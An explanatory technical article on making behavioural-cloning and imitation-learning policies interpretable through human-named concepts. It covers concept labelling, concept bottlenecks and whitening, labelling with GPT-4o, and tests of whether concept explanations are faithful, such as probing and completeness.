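# Human-interpretable concepts as explanations in behavioural cloning and imitation learning

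## Behavioural cloning, concepts and explanations

Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy recorded behaviour. While a person drives a car or flies a simulator, a computer logs what they could observe and what they did. A learning algorithm then fits a function from the observations to the actions. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn a skill from another agent's example. The function is now usually a neural network, which computes its output through thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers, so a clone can brake at the right moment without anyone being able to say what made it brake. One response is to give the network a short list of named concepts, such as "approaching a stopped vehicle", and to explain each prediction by the concepts active in the network at the time.

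### Learning from recorded behaviour

A trajectory is the record of a single drive or game. It consists of timesteps, sampled moments that each hold an observation o (such as a camera image or a list of speeds and distances) and the action a that the demonstrator took. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the model copies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) prefer the word "expert" in their survey of the field, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, though they allow that experts err. A policy π maps an observation to an action or, more usually, to a probability for every available action, written π(a | o).

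To clone the demonstrator, an engineer pools the timesteps of all trajectories into N pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ) and adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following number, the behavioural cloning loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Each term is the penalty for one timestep. If the demonstrator braked, a policy that gave braking a probability of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.22 for that timestep, and a policy that gave it 0.1 has a penalty of 2.30. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, engineers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions instead. The sum does not include the demonstrator's reason for braking. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to the recorded actions have the same loss, even if one responds to the brake lights of the car ahead and the other to something that merely tends to accompany them.

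Pooling the timesteps also discards their order. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, objected that an operator's decisions almost always depend on what has just happened and on the operator's goal, which exists only in the operator's brain. Many later policies take a sequence of past observations as input, which restores the history, but the log still doesn't record the goal.

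In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the environment returns a reward, a number that marks how desirable the last step was. The system tries out actions, sometimes over millions of steps, until it has a policy that collects a high total reward. A cloned policy gets no reward and, in the basic version, has no contact with the environment during training, so training it takes few resources. The well-known drawback is that each action affects the next observation when the policy is used, so a small error can lead it into situations that no demonstrator recorded, where it makes further errors. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count these compounding errors among the method's main challenges. The lack of a reward also matters for explanation, because a reward at least indicates what the behaviour is for, while plain cloning has only a record of what demonstrators did in each situation. Inverse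 reinforcement learning, another branch of imitation learning, tries to recover a reward from the demonstrations.

A clone can also be used to assess or predict what people do, rather than to act itself. *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2022) describes a system that learns manoeuvres from qualified flight instructors by behavioural cloning, then uses the clone's decisions to detect errors in students' flying. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) describes a network that predicts what a player intends to do, using data from people on a search-and-rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Compounding errors are a much smaller problem in forecasting, because each new observation comes from what the person actually did. A wrong explanation may do more harm there, because readers will easily mistake a statement about the forecast for a statement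 about the person.

### Why highlighted pixels explain little

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first list is the input (pixel brightnesses, for a camera image) and the last is the output (probabilities of actions). The list at any layer in between is the network's internal representation of that input, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each unit in the layer. By default, these axes have no particular meaning. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) distinguished the machine's vector space, which is spanned by pixels and neural activations, from the vector space of concepts in which people work. They defined an interpretation as a function from the machine's space to the human one.

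The most common explanations describe only the input. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel by its importance to the output, typically measured by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. If a car brakes and the map highlights the white van ahead, the map is equally compatible with a network that detected a stopped vehicle, a close vehicle or a large white surface. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) criticises pixel attributions in general because they do not connect to abstract concepts, while people want to know whether a given concept mattered.

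Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in them, and varied how often the captions were wrong from one network to the next. They then ran each network on pictures without captions to establish roughly whether it relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated the importance of each. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two kinds of saliency map and two of the caption settings, so it doesn't show that every method of marking pixels fails. But the workers did little better than chance with only two possible causes, which suggests that people may also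 struggle to interpret maps of a busy street.

### Concepts, labels and scores

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes tests of a real self-driving car running CW-Net, a network that reports concepts as percentages. When the car stopped next to a traffic cone, the driver first blamed the cone. However, CW-Net's concept for approaching a stopped vehicle was active, although there was no stopped vehicle.

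A concept here is a named property, chosen by people in advance, that either holds or doesn't hold at a given timestep. The concept label records which. For "approaching a stopped vehicle", a person or a program labels each timestep of the trajectory 1 if the car is closing on a stationary vehicle and 0 otherwise. The concept score is the number that the network computes for the same property. Beside the cone, the score was high although the correct label would have been 0, so the network was wrong to detect a stopped vehicle. The high score may still have been exactly the explanation the driver needed, since a planner (the part of the system that chooses the car's path) can stop for a vehicle that exists only in its internal representation. Whether the planner did stop for that reason is a question of faithfulness, i.e., whether the explanation matches what actually produced the output.

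Engineers can bring concepts into a network in three ways. The first is to train the network without them and then fit a small classifier, called a probe, that detects a concept from the network's internal activity. This leaves the policy unchanged, but Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, repeat the warning that a probe may detect a correlation that the network itself does not use. The second is to shape the internal representation during training, as concept whitening does, so that chosen axes align with chosen concepts and the remaining axes can carry other information that helps prediction. The third is to use a concept bottleneck, in which everything the policy uses from the observation must pass through its scores for a list of concepts. The list then explains much of what the policy does, but a missing concept can seriously harm the policy's performance.

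### From pilots' logs to image classifiers

Cloning dates back to the late 1980s, when a system called ALVINN mapped camera images directly to driving commands. In the 1990s, some researchers also wanted cloning to provide explanations. Bratko, who credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to Donald Michie, named two goals: clones that perform the task reliably, and transparent clones that help make the operator's skill explicit.

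*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) is an early example of behavioural cloning, set in a flight simulator. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) recounts that three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control events. An induction program turned the logs into decision trees, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. It treated each pilot separately because pilots fly the same plan differently; for example, they can hold altitude with the throttle or with the elevators. The trees then became the code of an autopilot. One take-off rule is, in effect, to pull back strongly on the stick if the elevation of the nose is no more than 4 and the airspeed is above zero, and otherwise to keep the pitch level.

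A rule like that needs no separate explanation, because anyone can read what the autopilot executes. Rules for harder manoeuvres were less readable. Bain and Sammut had to simplify the rules for a left turn drastically to make them intelligible in print, and they judged the early clones "brittle and difficult to understand". *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (Isaac and Sammut, 2003) describes a system that learns goals separately from the skill of reaching them, and reports that the resulting clones were more robust and easier to read.

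Deep networks that work from raw images have no such rules to read. The concept methods now available for them came out of image classification, where a network names what a picture shows. Kim and colleagues collected pictures of a concept, e.g., stripes, along with random pictures, and recorded the internal representation of each at some layer. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, v, is the concept activation vector. For a picture x with internal representation f(x), the sensitivity of the "zebra" score h to stripes is the derivative in that direction:

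S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score, and the share of zebra pictures with a positive value summarises the result for the whole class. The method works on a network that is already trained and can work with few examples. With 30 pictures per concept, it identified arms as the concept that mattered most for the class "dumbbell". Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fitting, typically 500 times, and kept only the concepts with consistent results.

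*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design, used in 2009 by systems that recognised faces and animals by first predicting their attributes and then classifying from those attributes. Networks trained directly from pixels to answers had since overtaken these systems. In the revived version, a network, g, predicts concept scores from an image, x, and a function, f, computes the answer from those scores only, giving f(g(x)). On knee x-rays, with ten clinical properties such as bone spurs as concepts, the best bottleneck models graded arthritis with a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an unconstrained network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the unconstrained network did better, with 17.5% errors against 19.9%. The design also allows concept interventions. For example, a radiologist can set the score for "bone spur" by hand and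 see how the grade changes. Interest has grown quickly since 2020. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2 works from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, argued that concept vectors fitted after training can be unreliable, because ordinary training does not guarantee that examples of a concept lie together in one easily separated region, and the directions for two unrelated concepts can nearly coincide. Their layer decorrelates the internal representation and rotates it so that each chosen axis responds most to examples of its concept. When they replaced a standard component of existing networks with this layer, accuracy was on par with the original after at most one extra pass through the training data. In an early layer, the axis that people had labelled "airplane" responded to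 white or grey objects on a blue background, which was what the network could compute at that depth.

### Whose reasons?

An explanation of a bird classifier can only be about the classifier, because a bird's species doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. A behavioural clone copies a person who had reasons for acting, so an explanation of its behaviour could be about the clone or that person. Medical grading lies between these cases because the network learns to reproduce doctors' judgements. Kim and colleagues examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease and found that its "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe stage. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate. The finding about aneurysms was useful to the doctor they consulted because it differed from her own reasons, and she wanted to tell the model to give that sign less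 weight.

Bratko described a behavioural clone that performed the same task as its demonstrator but in a different way. Students learned to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. Two who had succeeded tried for about a week to write their skill down as a program, but no version completed the task, so a demonstrator's own account of a skill is not a safe guide to it. One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later induced several working controllers from recordings of his own performance. The one Bratko examined changed the direction of the force about five times as often as Zalar did, and its movements looked more like a textbook controller's than like his. A perfectly faithful explanation of this clone would be a set of formulas over position, angle and their speeds, and would have taught a reader little about how Zalar controlled the cart.

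Bratko then recoded the same recordings in terms closer to what a person perceives, such as whether the pole leans left or is rotating right. The resulting tree suggested a simple strategy which, with some further rules found by experiment, produced behaviour very similar to Zalar's. Bratko called it a likely correct reconstruction of the skill. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim, since different causes can produce similar traces.

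Like Bratko's recoding, named concepts are attractive because they describe the situation in words the demonstrator might have used. But the concept scores come from the network, not the demonstrator. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the concept's value within the model, not the concept in the world. It doesn't change what the demonstrator was thinking either. When a clone brakes and its active concept is "approaching a stopped vehicle", it is unclear whether that is the demonstrator's reason or the model's.

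## Labelling the timesteps where a concept holds

Before we can test whether a clone brakes because of a stopped vehicle, a person or a program must label the timesteps at which the car was approaching one. The network receives these labelled timesteps but no definition of "approaching a stopped vehicle", so its concept score will track whatever the timesteps have in common.

### What a label records

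Write y(c, τ, t) for the label, 1 or 0, of concept c at timestep t of trajectory τ. The example set of c contains the observations from all timesteps where it holds, across all trajectories:

X_c = { o_t : y(c, τ, t) = 1 }

Concept whitening aligns its axes using only the example sets. Probes and bottlenecks also need timesteps labelled 0, because they learn to distinguish whether the concept holds.

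The example sets in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* contain belief states instead of raw observations. A belief state is a grid over the building that gives the probability of each type of block (such as a door or a victim) at each position, based on what the player has seen so far. A fixed rule adds each new observation to the grid and lets old information fade.

Each label applies to a timestep rather than an image. A parked van looks the same from a car rolling towards it as from a car standing still behind it, but only the first car is approaching a stopped vehicle, so a single label for the image would be wrong for one of the two timesteps.

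Labellers also need a way to mark timesteps that nobody has checked. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, label each pair of image and concept 1 for present, 0 for absent or −1 for not annotated, and their training loss skips the pairs labelled −1. The same scheme suits recorded behaviour, where filling the gaps with zeros would train the network to treat the concept as absent at unchecked timesteps.

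### Where labels come from

Labelling takes the least work when a program can compute the labels from the log, as it can for seven of the ten Minecraft concepts. Four of these are intervals of mission time (up to 3 minutes, 3 to 5, 5 to 8, and over 8). The other three record whether the player's field of view contains a door or opening, a critical victim, or a non-critical victim.

Other labels apply to a whole episode. The remaining three Minecraft concepts describe what the researchers told the participant before the mission. A critical victim takes 15 seconds to treat and earns 30 points, while any other victim takes 7.5 seconds and earns 10, so treating critical victims earns more points per second. A signal also sounds near rooms with victims, once for a non-critical victim and twice for a critical one. The researchers told some participants neither fact, some only about the points,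 and some both. A researcher notes the condition once, and a program copies it to every timestep of the mission.

Log entries don't show whether some concepts hold, such as whether a cyclist is hesitating or a pedestrian has waved a car on. A person or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, has to judge when these concepts hold.

Labelling can combine programs and judges. In *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026), a program uses a robot's recorded states to split a demonstration at its key moments. A vision-language model then writes an instruction for each piece, so each timestep is labelled with the instruction for its piece rather than one for the whole trajectory. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model names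 the features that matter in a video game, then writes a program to compute them from images that another tool has already divided into objects. For a skiing game, the features include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree. The model's judgement is used once, to write code that a person can read, whereas a model that labels frame by frame may make different errors on different frames. But a mistake in the code will recur at every timestep it applies to.

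### What a concept describes

"Critical victim in field of view" describes the demonstrator's surroundings, so the label shows that the victim was visible but not that the player noticed. A player who was watching a fire on the other side of the screen gets the same label as one who was looking straight at the victim.

The knowledge conditions describe what the demonstrator knows, or at least what the briefing told them. The label stays the same even if a player who was never told about the beeps works out their meaning in the fourth minute. Because the label is constant over a mission, it cannot explain why a player turned at one timestep and not at the one before, although it could explain why two players treat the same door differently. Repeating the label at every timestep also adds no independent evidence, so 75 missions provide at most 75 independent observations about briefings.

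The belief grid has no entry for the briefing or the clock, so a network that works from the grid can only infer them from indirect evidence, such as which rooms the player has explored. A label can therefore be correct at every timestep and still be hard or impossible to recover from the observation.

Other concepts describe the behaviour itself, such as "stopped", "turning left" or "grasping". These are easy to compute but make poor explanations. "Stopped" hardly explains stopping, because the label and the action come from the same entry in the log, so a perfect score for the concept only restates the prediction. A useful test is whether the concept could hold while the demonstrator did something else. "Approaching a parked van" passes, because the driver can brake or steer round the van. But "approaching" partly describes the driver's own movement, and the label drops to 0 once the car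 has stopped. Concepts that cover a longer stretch of behaviour are more informative. "Overtaking", for example, helps to explain a slight turn of the wheel to the right, because a driver can make the same turn for other reasons.

### Concepts that are hard to place in time

An approach to a stationary vehicle has no definite start. A rule can set one, e.g., when the gap is first under 40 metres and shrinking, but someone has to choose the threshold. At two timesteps per second, labellers who place the start two seconds apart disagree about four timesteps in each approach.

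*HiMaCon* (2025), a method that finds the stages of robot demonstrations without labels, makes this choice explicit. It gives each timestep a vector and measures the distance between two vectors by the angle between them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A stage continues for as long as every pair of vectors in it is closer than a threshold ε. In a recording of a robot opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it, a high ε produces long stages, such as one for putting the bowl in the drawer, and a low ε produces shorter movements. No single value of ε is the right one. People who label named concepts also have to choose where each concept starts and ends, usually without a parameter that makes the choice visible. They can leave doubtful timesteps unlabelled, but then they can't check the network's scores at those timesteps.

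Some concepts depend on history. In the skiing game, the skier has to tilt left and right to keep up speed, and a single image doesn't show which way the skier is moving. The vision-language model therefore marks each feature as computable from one frame or as needing several, and horizontal speed needs several. The labels can capture such concepts because y depends on the timestep and can draw on everything before it. But a network that receives only the current image will get identical inputs with opposite labels, and the best score it can learn for them is the proportion of cases in which the concept held. To tell these cases apart, it needs past frames or a summary of them, such as the belief grid.

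The hardest concepts to label are those that depend on what happens later, such as "about to turn left". A labeller with the complete recording can look ahead. The Minecraft researchers did this for their network's training target, the place where the player intends to go. Where possible, they built the target partly from the place the player next reached. *AutoCGP* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for robot arms, similarly defines the goal at a timestep as the robot's state when the current stage ends and the next begins. Hindsight is reasonable for a training target, but it gives the wrong label when someone changes their mind. A player who sets off for one room, hears two beeps and diverts to another will appear to have intended the second room from the start.

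A concept labelled using later timesteps is questionable as an explanation. Suppose "about to brake" is labelled 1 whenever the driver brakes within the next three seconds. The network has no access to later timesteps when it is in use, so its score for the concept is a prediction of braking. Using that score to explain why the network predicts braking is circular.

### What 75 missions would cost by hand

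Labelling ten concepts by hand in the Minecraft data could take 500 hours. A mission lasts up to 10 minutes and a timestep about half a second, which gives up to 1,200 timesteps per mission and 90,000 for all 75. Ten concepts would then require up to 900,000 judgements, which I assume take two seconds each.

This is an upper bound, because people who label video usually mark where a concept starts and ends and let software fill in the rest. The researchers avoided nearly all of the work anyway. Programs could compute the seven clock and view concepts, which account for up to 630,000 of the labels. The other 270,000 are copies of 75 entries in a list of briefings.

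The setting made labelling easier. A game can record where every object is, and the experiment controlled what the participants knew. Concepts such as "the player is lost" or "the player has given up on this room" would have required someone's judgement to label, and none like them is on the list. Ease of labelling may therefore have influenced which concepts the explanations could mention. On a real road, even "pedestrian in view" requires a detector, and the detector's mistakes become mistakes in the labels.

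### Choosing which timesteps to label

When labels need a judge, it makes sense to ask only about the timesteps that will teach the network most. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) studies how few labels are enough to train a concept bottleneck policy, though its policies learn from reward, not imitation. An earlier method for such policies needed concept labels for every state visited in training, or 1 million to 15 million labels in the five test environments.

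Their algorithm spends a fixed budget of labels over several rounds, between two and five in the main experiments. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random 2% or 10% of the states it passes through. Successive frames are nearly identical, and this thinning makes the pool more varied.
2. Five separate concept networks train on the labels collected so far and then predict the concepts for every state in the pool.
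3. The algorithm requests labels for the states on which the five networks disagree most. It does this in batches and retrains the networks after each one.
4. The policy's own concept layer trains on all the labels. The algorithm then freezes that layer and trains the rest of the policy by reward, which produces the policy for the next round.

For a concept with distinct values, the disagreement about a state s is the share of networks that depart from the most common answer:

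α(s) = 1 − (votes for the most common answer) / N

If three of five networks predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, α is 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0 and a label would probably improve them little. For continuous concepts, such as an angle, the algorithm uses the variance of the five predictions.

The rounds matter because a policy visits different states as it improves. For example, when the task is to balance a pole on a cart using images, an untrained policy drops the pole at once and never produces examples of it held steady. On this task, a version with a single round earned only 53% of the achievable reward, against 100% for the full algorithm. Without the thinning, reward fell from 99% to 78% on DoorKey, a grid world where the system must fetch a key and open a door. Without selection by disagreement, reward fell from 99% to 58% on DynamicObstacles, a grid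 world with moving balls to avoid. The five runs behind that 58% average varied so widely that it is only a rough guide.

The table shows the full algorithm's results, first with correct labels, then with labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Reward is given as a percentage of the reward obtained by a policy trained on the true concept values.

| Environment | Concepts | States labelled | Reward, correct labels | Concept error, correct labels | GPT-4o's labelling error | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
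|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 100% | 0.02 (squared error) | 0.24 (squared error) | 6% |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 99% | 5% | 30% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 99% | 0% | 13% | 88% |
| Boxing (Atari) | 8 | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 82% | 22% |
| Pong (Atari) | 7 | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 87% | 13% |

The labelling budgets are small when counted in states, but the annotator supplies a value for every concept in each state. For DoorKey, 300 states with 12 concepts require 3,600 values. Programs simulated a perfectly accurate human annotator by extracting these values from the games' code or memory.

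The Pong results show that a policy's reward is not a reliable measure of how accurate its concepts are. With 1,000 labelled states, the policy earned 99% of the achievable reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Some of those errors may be tiny, because a Pong value counts as wrong even if it misses by one step on a scale of hundreds. Still, Ye and colleagues raised the budget to 5,000 labelled states to reduce the error.

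Only part of this applies to behavioural cloning. The demonstrator's recordings are complete before training starts, so the states don't shift from round to round and there is much less reason for the rounds. Thinning and selection by disagreement should still help, since neighbouring timesteps in a recording are just as repetitive, but the experiments don't test this. When the clone acts for itself, compounding errors will take it into states that weren't recorded, and labels chosen from the recordings can't show whether its concept scores are accurate there.

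### Machine annotators

For the cart and pole, GPT-4o received four successive frames and the last action. Its squared error was 0.01 for the cart's position and the pole's angle, which are visible in one frame, but 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity, which require comparing frames. In Pong, where the concepts include the paddle's acceleration and its rate of change, GPT-4o mislabelled every concept at least 78% of the time.

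GPT-4o also made mistakes on simple questions in DoorKey. It misjudged whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though the instructions had explained that an open door disappears from the picture. It also misjudged which way the triangle representing the player was pointing 28% of the time. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these rates probably overstate the errors of current ones. It is sensible to measure the error for each concept separately on a sample with known answers, as Ye and colleagues did, because a good average can hide a concept whose labels are useless.

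Labelling more states with a faulty annotator did not reliably help. In Boxing, reward fell from 34% to 22% as the number of labelled states rose from 1,000 to 3,000. On the two grid worlds, the trained network's concept error almost equalled GPT-4o's (31% against 30%, and 13% against 13%). This suggests that the network learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels, including the mistakes, so its score for "door open" is closer to a prediction of whether GPT-4o would label the door as open.

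### When labels are wrong

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much wrong concept labels harm image classification. They flipped each label with a fixed probability in the dataset of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used to test their bottlenecks. The network identified the species correctly 74.3% of the time with clean labels, 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped, and 4.0% with 40% flipped. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%.

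The errors behind that average were concentrated in about 23% of the 112 concepts, which lost more accuracy than the mean. At 40% noise, the network was right about these concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer all belonged to this group, so the concepts that an explanation would cite first were the ones that noisy labels had damaged most. Even when every concept score was corrected by hand afterwards, the network trained at 40% noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, below the clean network without any corrections, because the function from concepts to species had also learned from bad scores.

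Labelling errors are especially harmful for rare concepts, and many concepts in recorded behaviour are rare. If a concept holds at 900 of 90,000 timesteps (1%) and a labeller gets 10% of all timesteps wrong, the example set keeps 810 true examples and gains 8,910 false ones, so more than nine-tenths of the examples don't show the concept. A layer that aligns an axis with this set will align it mostly with ordinary driving or play, even though the axis is labelled with the rare concept.

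Better training recovers some of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Park and colleagues used a method that favours parameter settings where small changes barely affect the training loss, and raised species accuracy at 20% noise from 50.4% to 54.2%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one based on preferences, and reports that concept scores generally held up better when between 10% and 40% of the labels were flipped. Both papers tested random flips on image classifiers. Errors in labels for behaviour are likely to be more regular, as when a labeller always marks an approach two seconds late. A network can learn a regular error as easily as the concept itself, and if the test labels share the error, its measured accuracy will still be high.

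### Concepts discovered from the data

Given these costs and errors, some researchers let an algorithm find the concepts. Zhou and colleagues object to human labels on two grounds: they take a great deal of work, and people's categories may fit a robot's body and surroundings badly. Their system learns K numbered codes, each with its own vector α_k. An encoder turns the robot's recorded posture and movement at timestep t into a vector e_t and assigns the nearest code:

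k_t = argmin_k ‖e_t − α_k‖

Training favours codes that help another network predict the robot's state at the end of the current stage. A policy then learns from the demonstrations to choose a code at each timestep and to act based on that code. On the most variable version of a coffee-making task, this policy succeeded in 72% of 50 trials, compared with 40% for the same type of policy without codes. On the harder version of a threading task, both policies succeeded in 28%.

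These results measure performance, and the comparison did not include a policy trained on human concept labels, so they don't show that human categories fit badly. *HiMaCon* comes closer to testing this. On 90 simulated tasks, the same type of policy succeeded 89.6% of the time with discovered concepts and 82.7% with representations learned using verbal labels for elementary actions. The two methods differ in other ways too, but good performance did not require verbal labels.

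People still have to put the codes into words before they can be used as explanations. Zhou and colleagues looked at the matching video and described code 4 as placing an object, code 8 as moving towards an object to pick it up and code 10 as pulling a drawer handle. These all describe behaviour, as expected from an encoder that works from the robot's own posture and movement. "The arm pulled because code 10 was active" therefore only restates the behaviour, as does explaining a stop by "stopped". People are also needed to check what the learned concepts mean. To show that its vectors correspond to recognisable steps, *HiMaCon* grouped timesteps by sub-goals that people had identified, which are themselves concept labels, and found that vectors were most similar within the same sub-goal.

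Researchers who build bottlenecks for image classifiers have worked through the same argument in more detail. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), De Santis and colleagues object that people and language models usually choose concepts without regard to the training data or to what the network can distinguish. They add that a network may have learned something its users haven't, and point to chess grandmasters who learned concepts extracted from AlphaZero. They therefore start from a trained network and use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then give GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and it proposes a name for the feature.

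De Santis and colleagues treat that name as "only a hypothesis". An earlier work in this line, *Discover-then-Name* (2024), also notes that sparsity doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts, although the features often did match in its experiments. De Santis and colleagues therefore use GPT-4.1 to label up to 1,000 images for each concept, and they train the bottleneck on those labels instead of the original features. This moves the labelling to a later stage and gives it to a machine, which introduces its own errors.

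Filtering can also remove concepts that an explanation should include. In *Concepts from Representations*, language models score the candidate concepts and discard those with low scores, including any that describe shortcuts such as the background of a picture. This is sensible when the aim is a better classifier, but when the aim is to find out what an existing clone relies on, a shortcut may be the most important thing to report. For example, if a clone brakes whenever a certain building comes into view, the explanation should mention the building.

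Whether to label a concept or use a discovery algorithm depends on what the investigator already suspects. To find out whether a clone responds to brake lights, someone has to label brake lights, because a discovery algorithm may never isolate a feature for them. Discovery is more useful when nobody suspected the building, but someone must then check, timestep by timestep, that the new feature is active when the building is in view.

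## What makes a concept explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Concept labels can show that an obstacle was ahead when a cloned driving policy braked, but not that the obstacle made it brake. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached that prediction.

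### Why people can't grade faithfulness

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, so they would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

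They also advise against grading explanations by comparing them with correct answers supplied by people, since a model's mistakes need explaining too. Matching the demonstrator's own reason makes an explanation of a behavioural clone more plausible but not more faithful, though that reason is an especially tempting choice of correct answer.

### Two clones of one driver

Suppose a recording has 1,000 timesteps and the driver brakes exactly when an obstacle is ahead. This happens in 10 separate runs of 20 timesteps, with a clear road before and after each run. Two clones receive the camera image and the driver's previous action. Clone A brakes when it detects an obstacle in the image, so it matches the driver at every timestep. Clone B ignores the image and repeats the driver's previous action. It is wrong twice per run, at the first timestep of braking and the first timestep after braking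 ends, so it makes 20 errors and matches the driver at 98% of timesteps.

"It brakes because of the obstacle" explains A faithfully but not B, even though it fits B's actions at 980 of the 1,000 timesteps. It sounds right for B because it is true of the driver. If we graded explanations by the driver's reasons, we would wrongly mark this one correct for B.

Researchers commonly use four tests to check whether a concept explains a model's output. The table shows the result each test would give for the obstacle.

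| Test | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the obstacle from the clone's internal representation | 100% correct | At least 98% correct |
| Predict the clone's action from the obstacle | 100% correct | 98% correct |
| Set the obstacle score to 0 by hand while the clone is braking | Stops braking | Depends on what the score tracks |
| Remove the obstacle from the image in mid-run | Stops braking | Keeps braking |

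### Decoding the concept

A probe on B's internal representation would detect the obstacle with at least 98% accuracy, even though B ignores the image. The representation has to contain the driver's previous action, which alone is enough to predict correctly at 980 timesteps whether an obstacle is ahead.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed with language networks that a probe can detect a property that is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then trained probes to detect the tense of the main verb. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. The probe on the simplest network was still right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing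 would be right 50% of the time.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. A driving network that starts from a general-purpose image model may likewise contain information about many objects that never affect its driving.

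*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2020) proposed removing a property from a network's internal representation and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. In tests on the language model BERT, it found no correlation between how well a probe detected a property and how much the task depended on that property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which other experiments must then confirm.

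A failed probe can be more informative. If even a flexible probe with plenty of data can't find the obstacle in any layer, the clone is probably not responding to it. But a simple probe may fail only because the network stores the concept in a form the probe can't detect.

### Predicting the output from the concepts

Another approach is to ask whether a list of concepts contains enough information to recover the model's output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this completeness. They start with a trained network f and compute concept scores v(x) from one of its layers. They then train a function g to convert the scores back into a representation for that layer, and run the rest of the network, h, on the result:

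completeness = (sup_g P[y = h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = f(x)] − a)

Here y is the correct answer, a is the accuracy of random guessing, and f(x) and h(g(v(x))) each stand for the most probable answer they give. The numerator uses the best accuracy that any g can achieve from the scores alone. The result is 1 if the scores are enough to match the network's accuracy and 0 if they are no better than guessing.

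Completeness is a property of a whole list of concepts, not of any single concept. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts hold, where each concept holds independently with probability 1/2. The full list has a completeness of 1. If any one concept is missing, completeness falls to 0 because the others predict the output no better than chance.

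When used on a clone, the formula can give a high score to a concept the clone doesn't use, because y is the driver's recorded action rather than the clone's output. Suppose a layer of B still contains information about the obstacle, but later layers ignore it. The obstacle predicts the driver's action 100% of the time, B predicts it 98% of the time, and guessing between two actions is right 50% of the time. The completeness of "obstacle ahead" is then (1 − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5) = 1.04, where 1 means fully complete.

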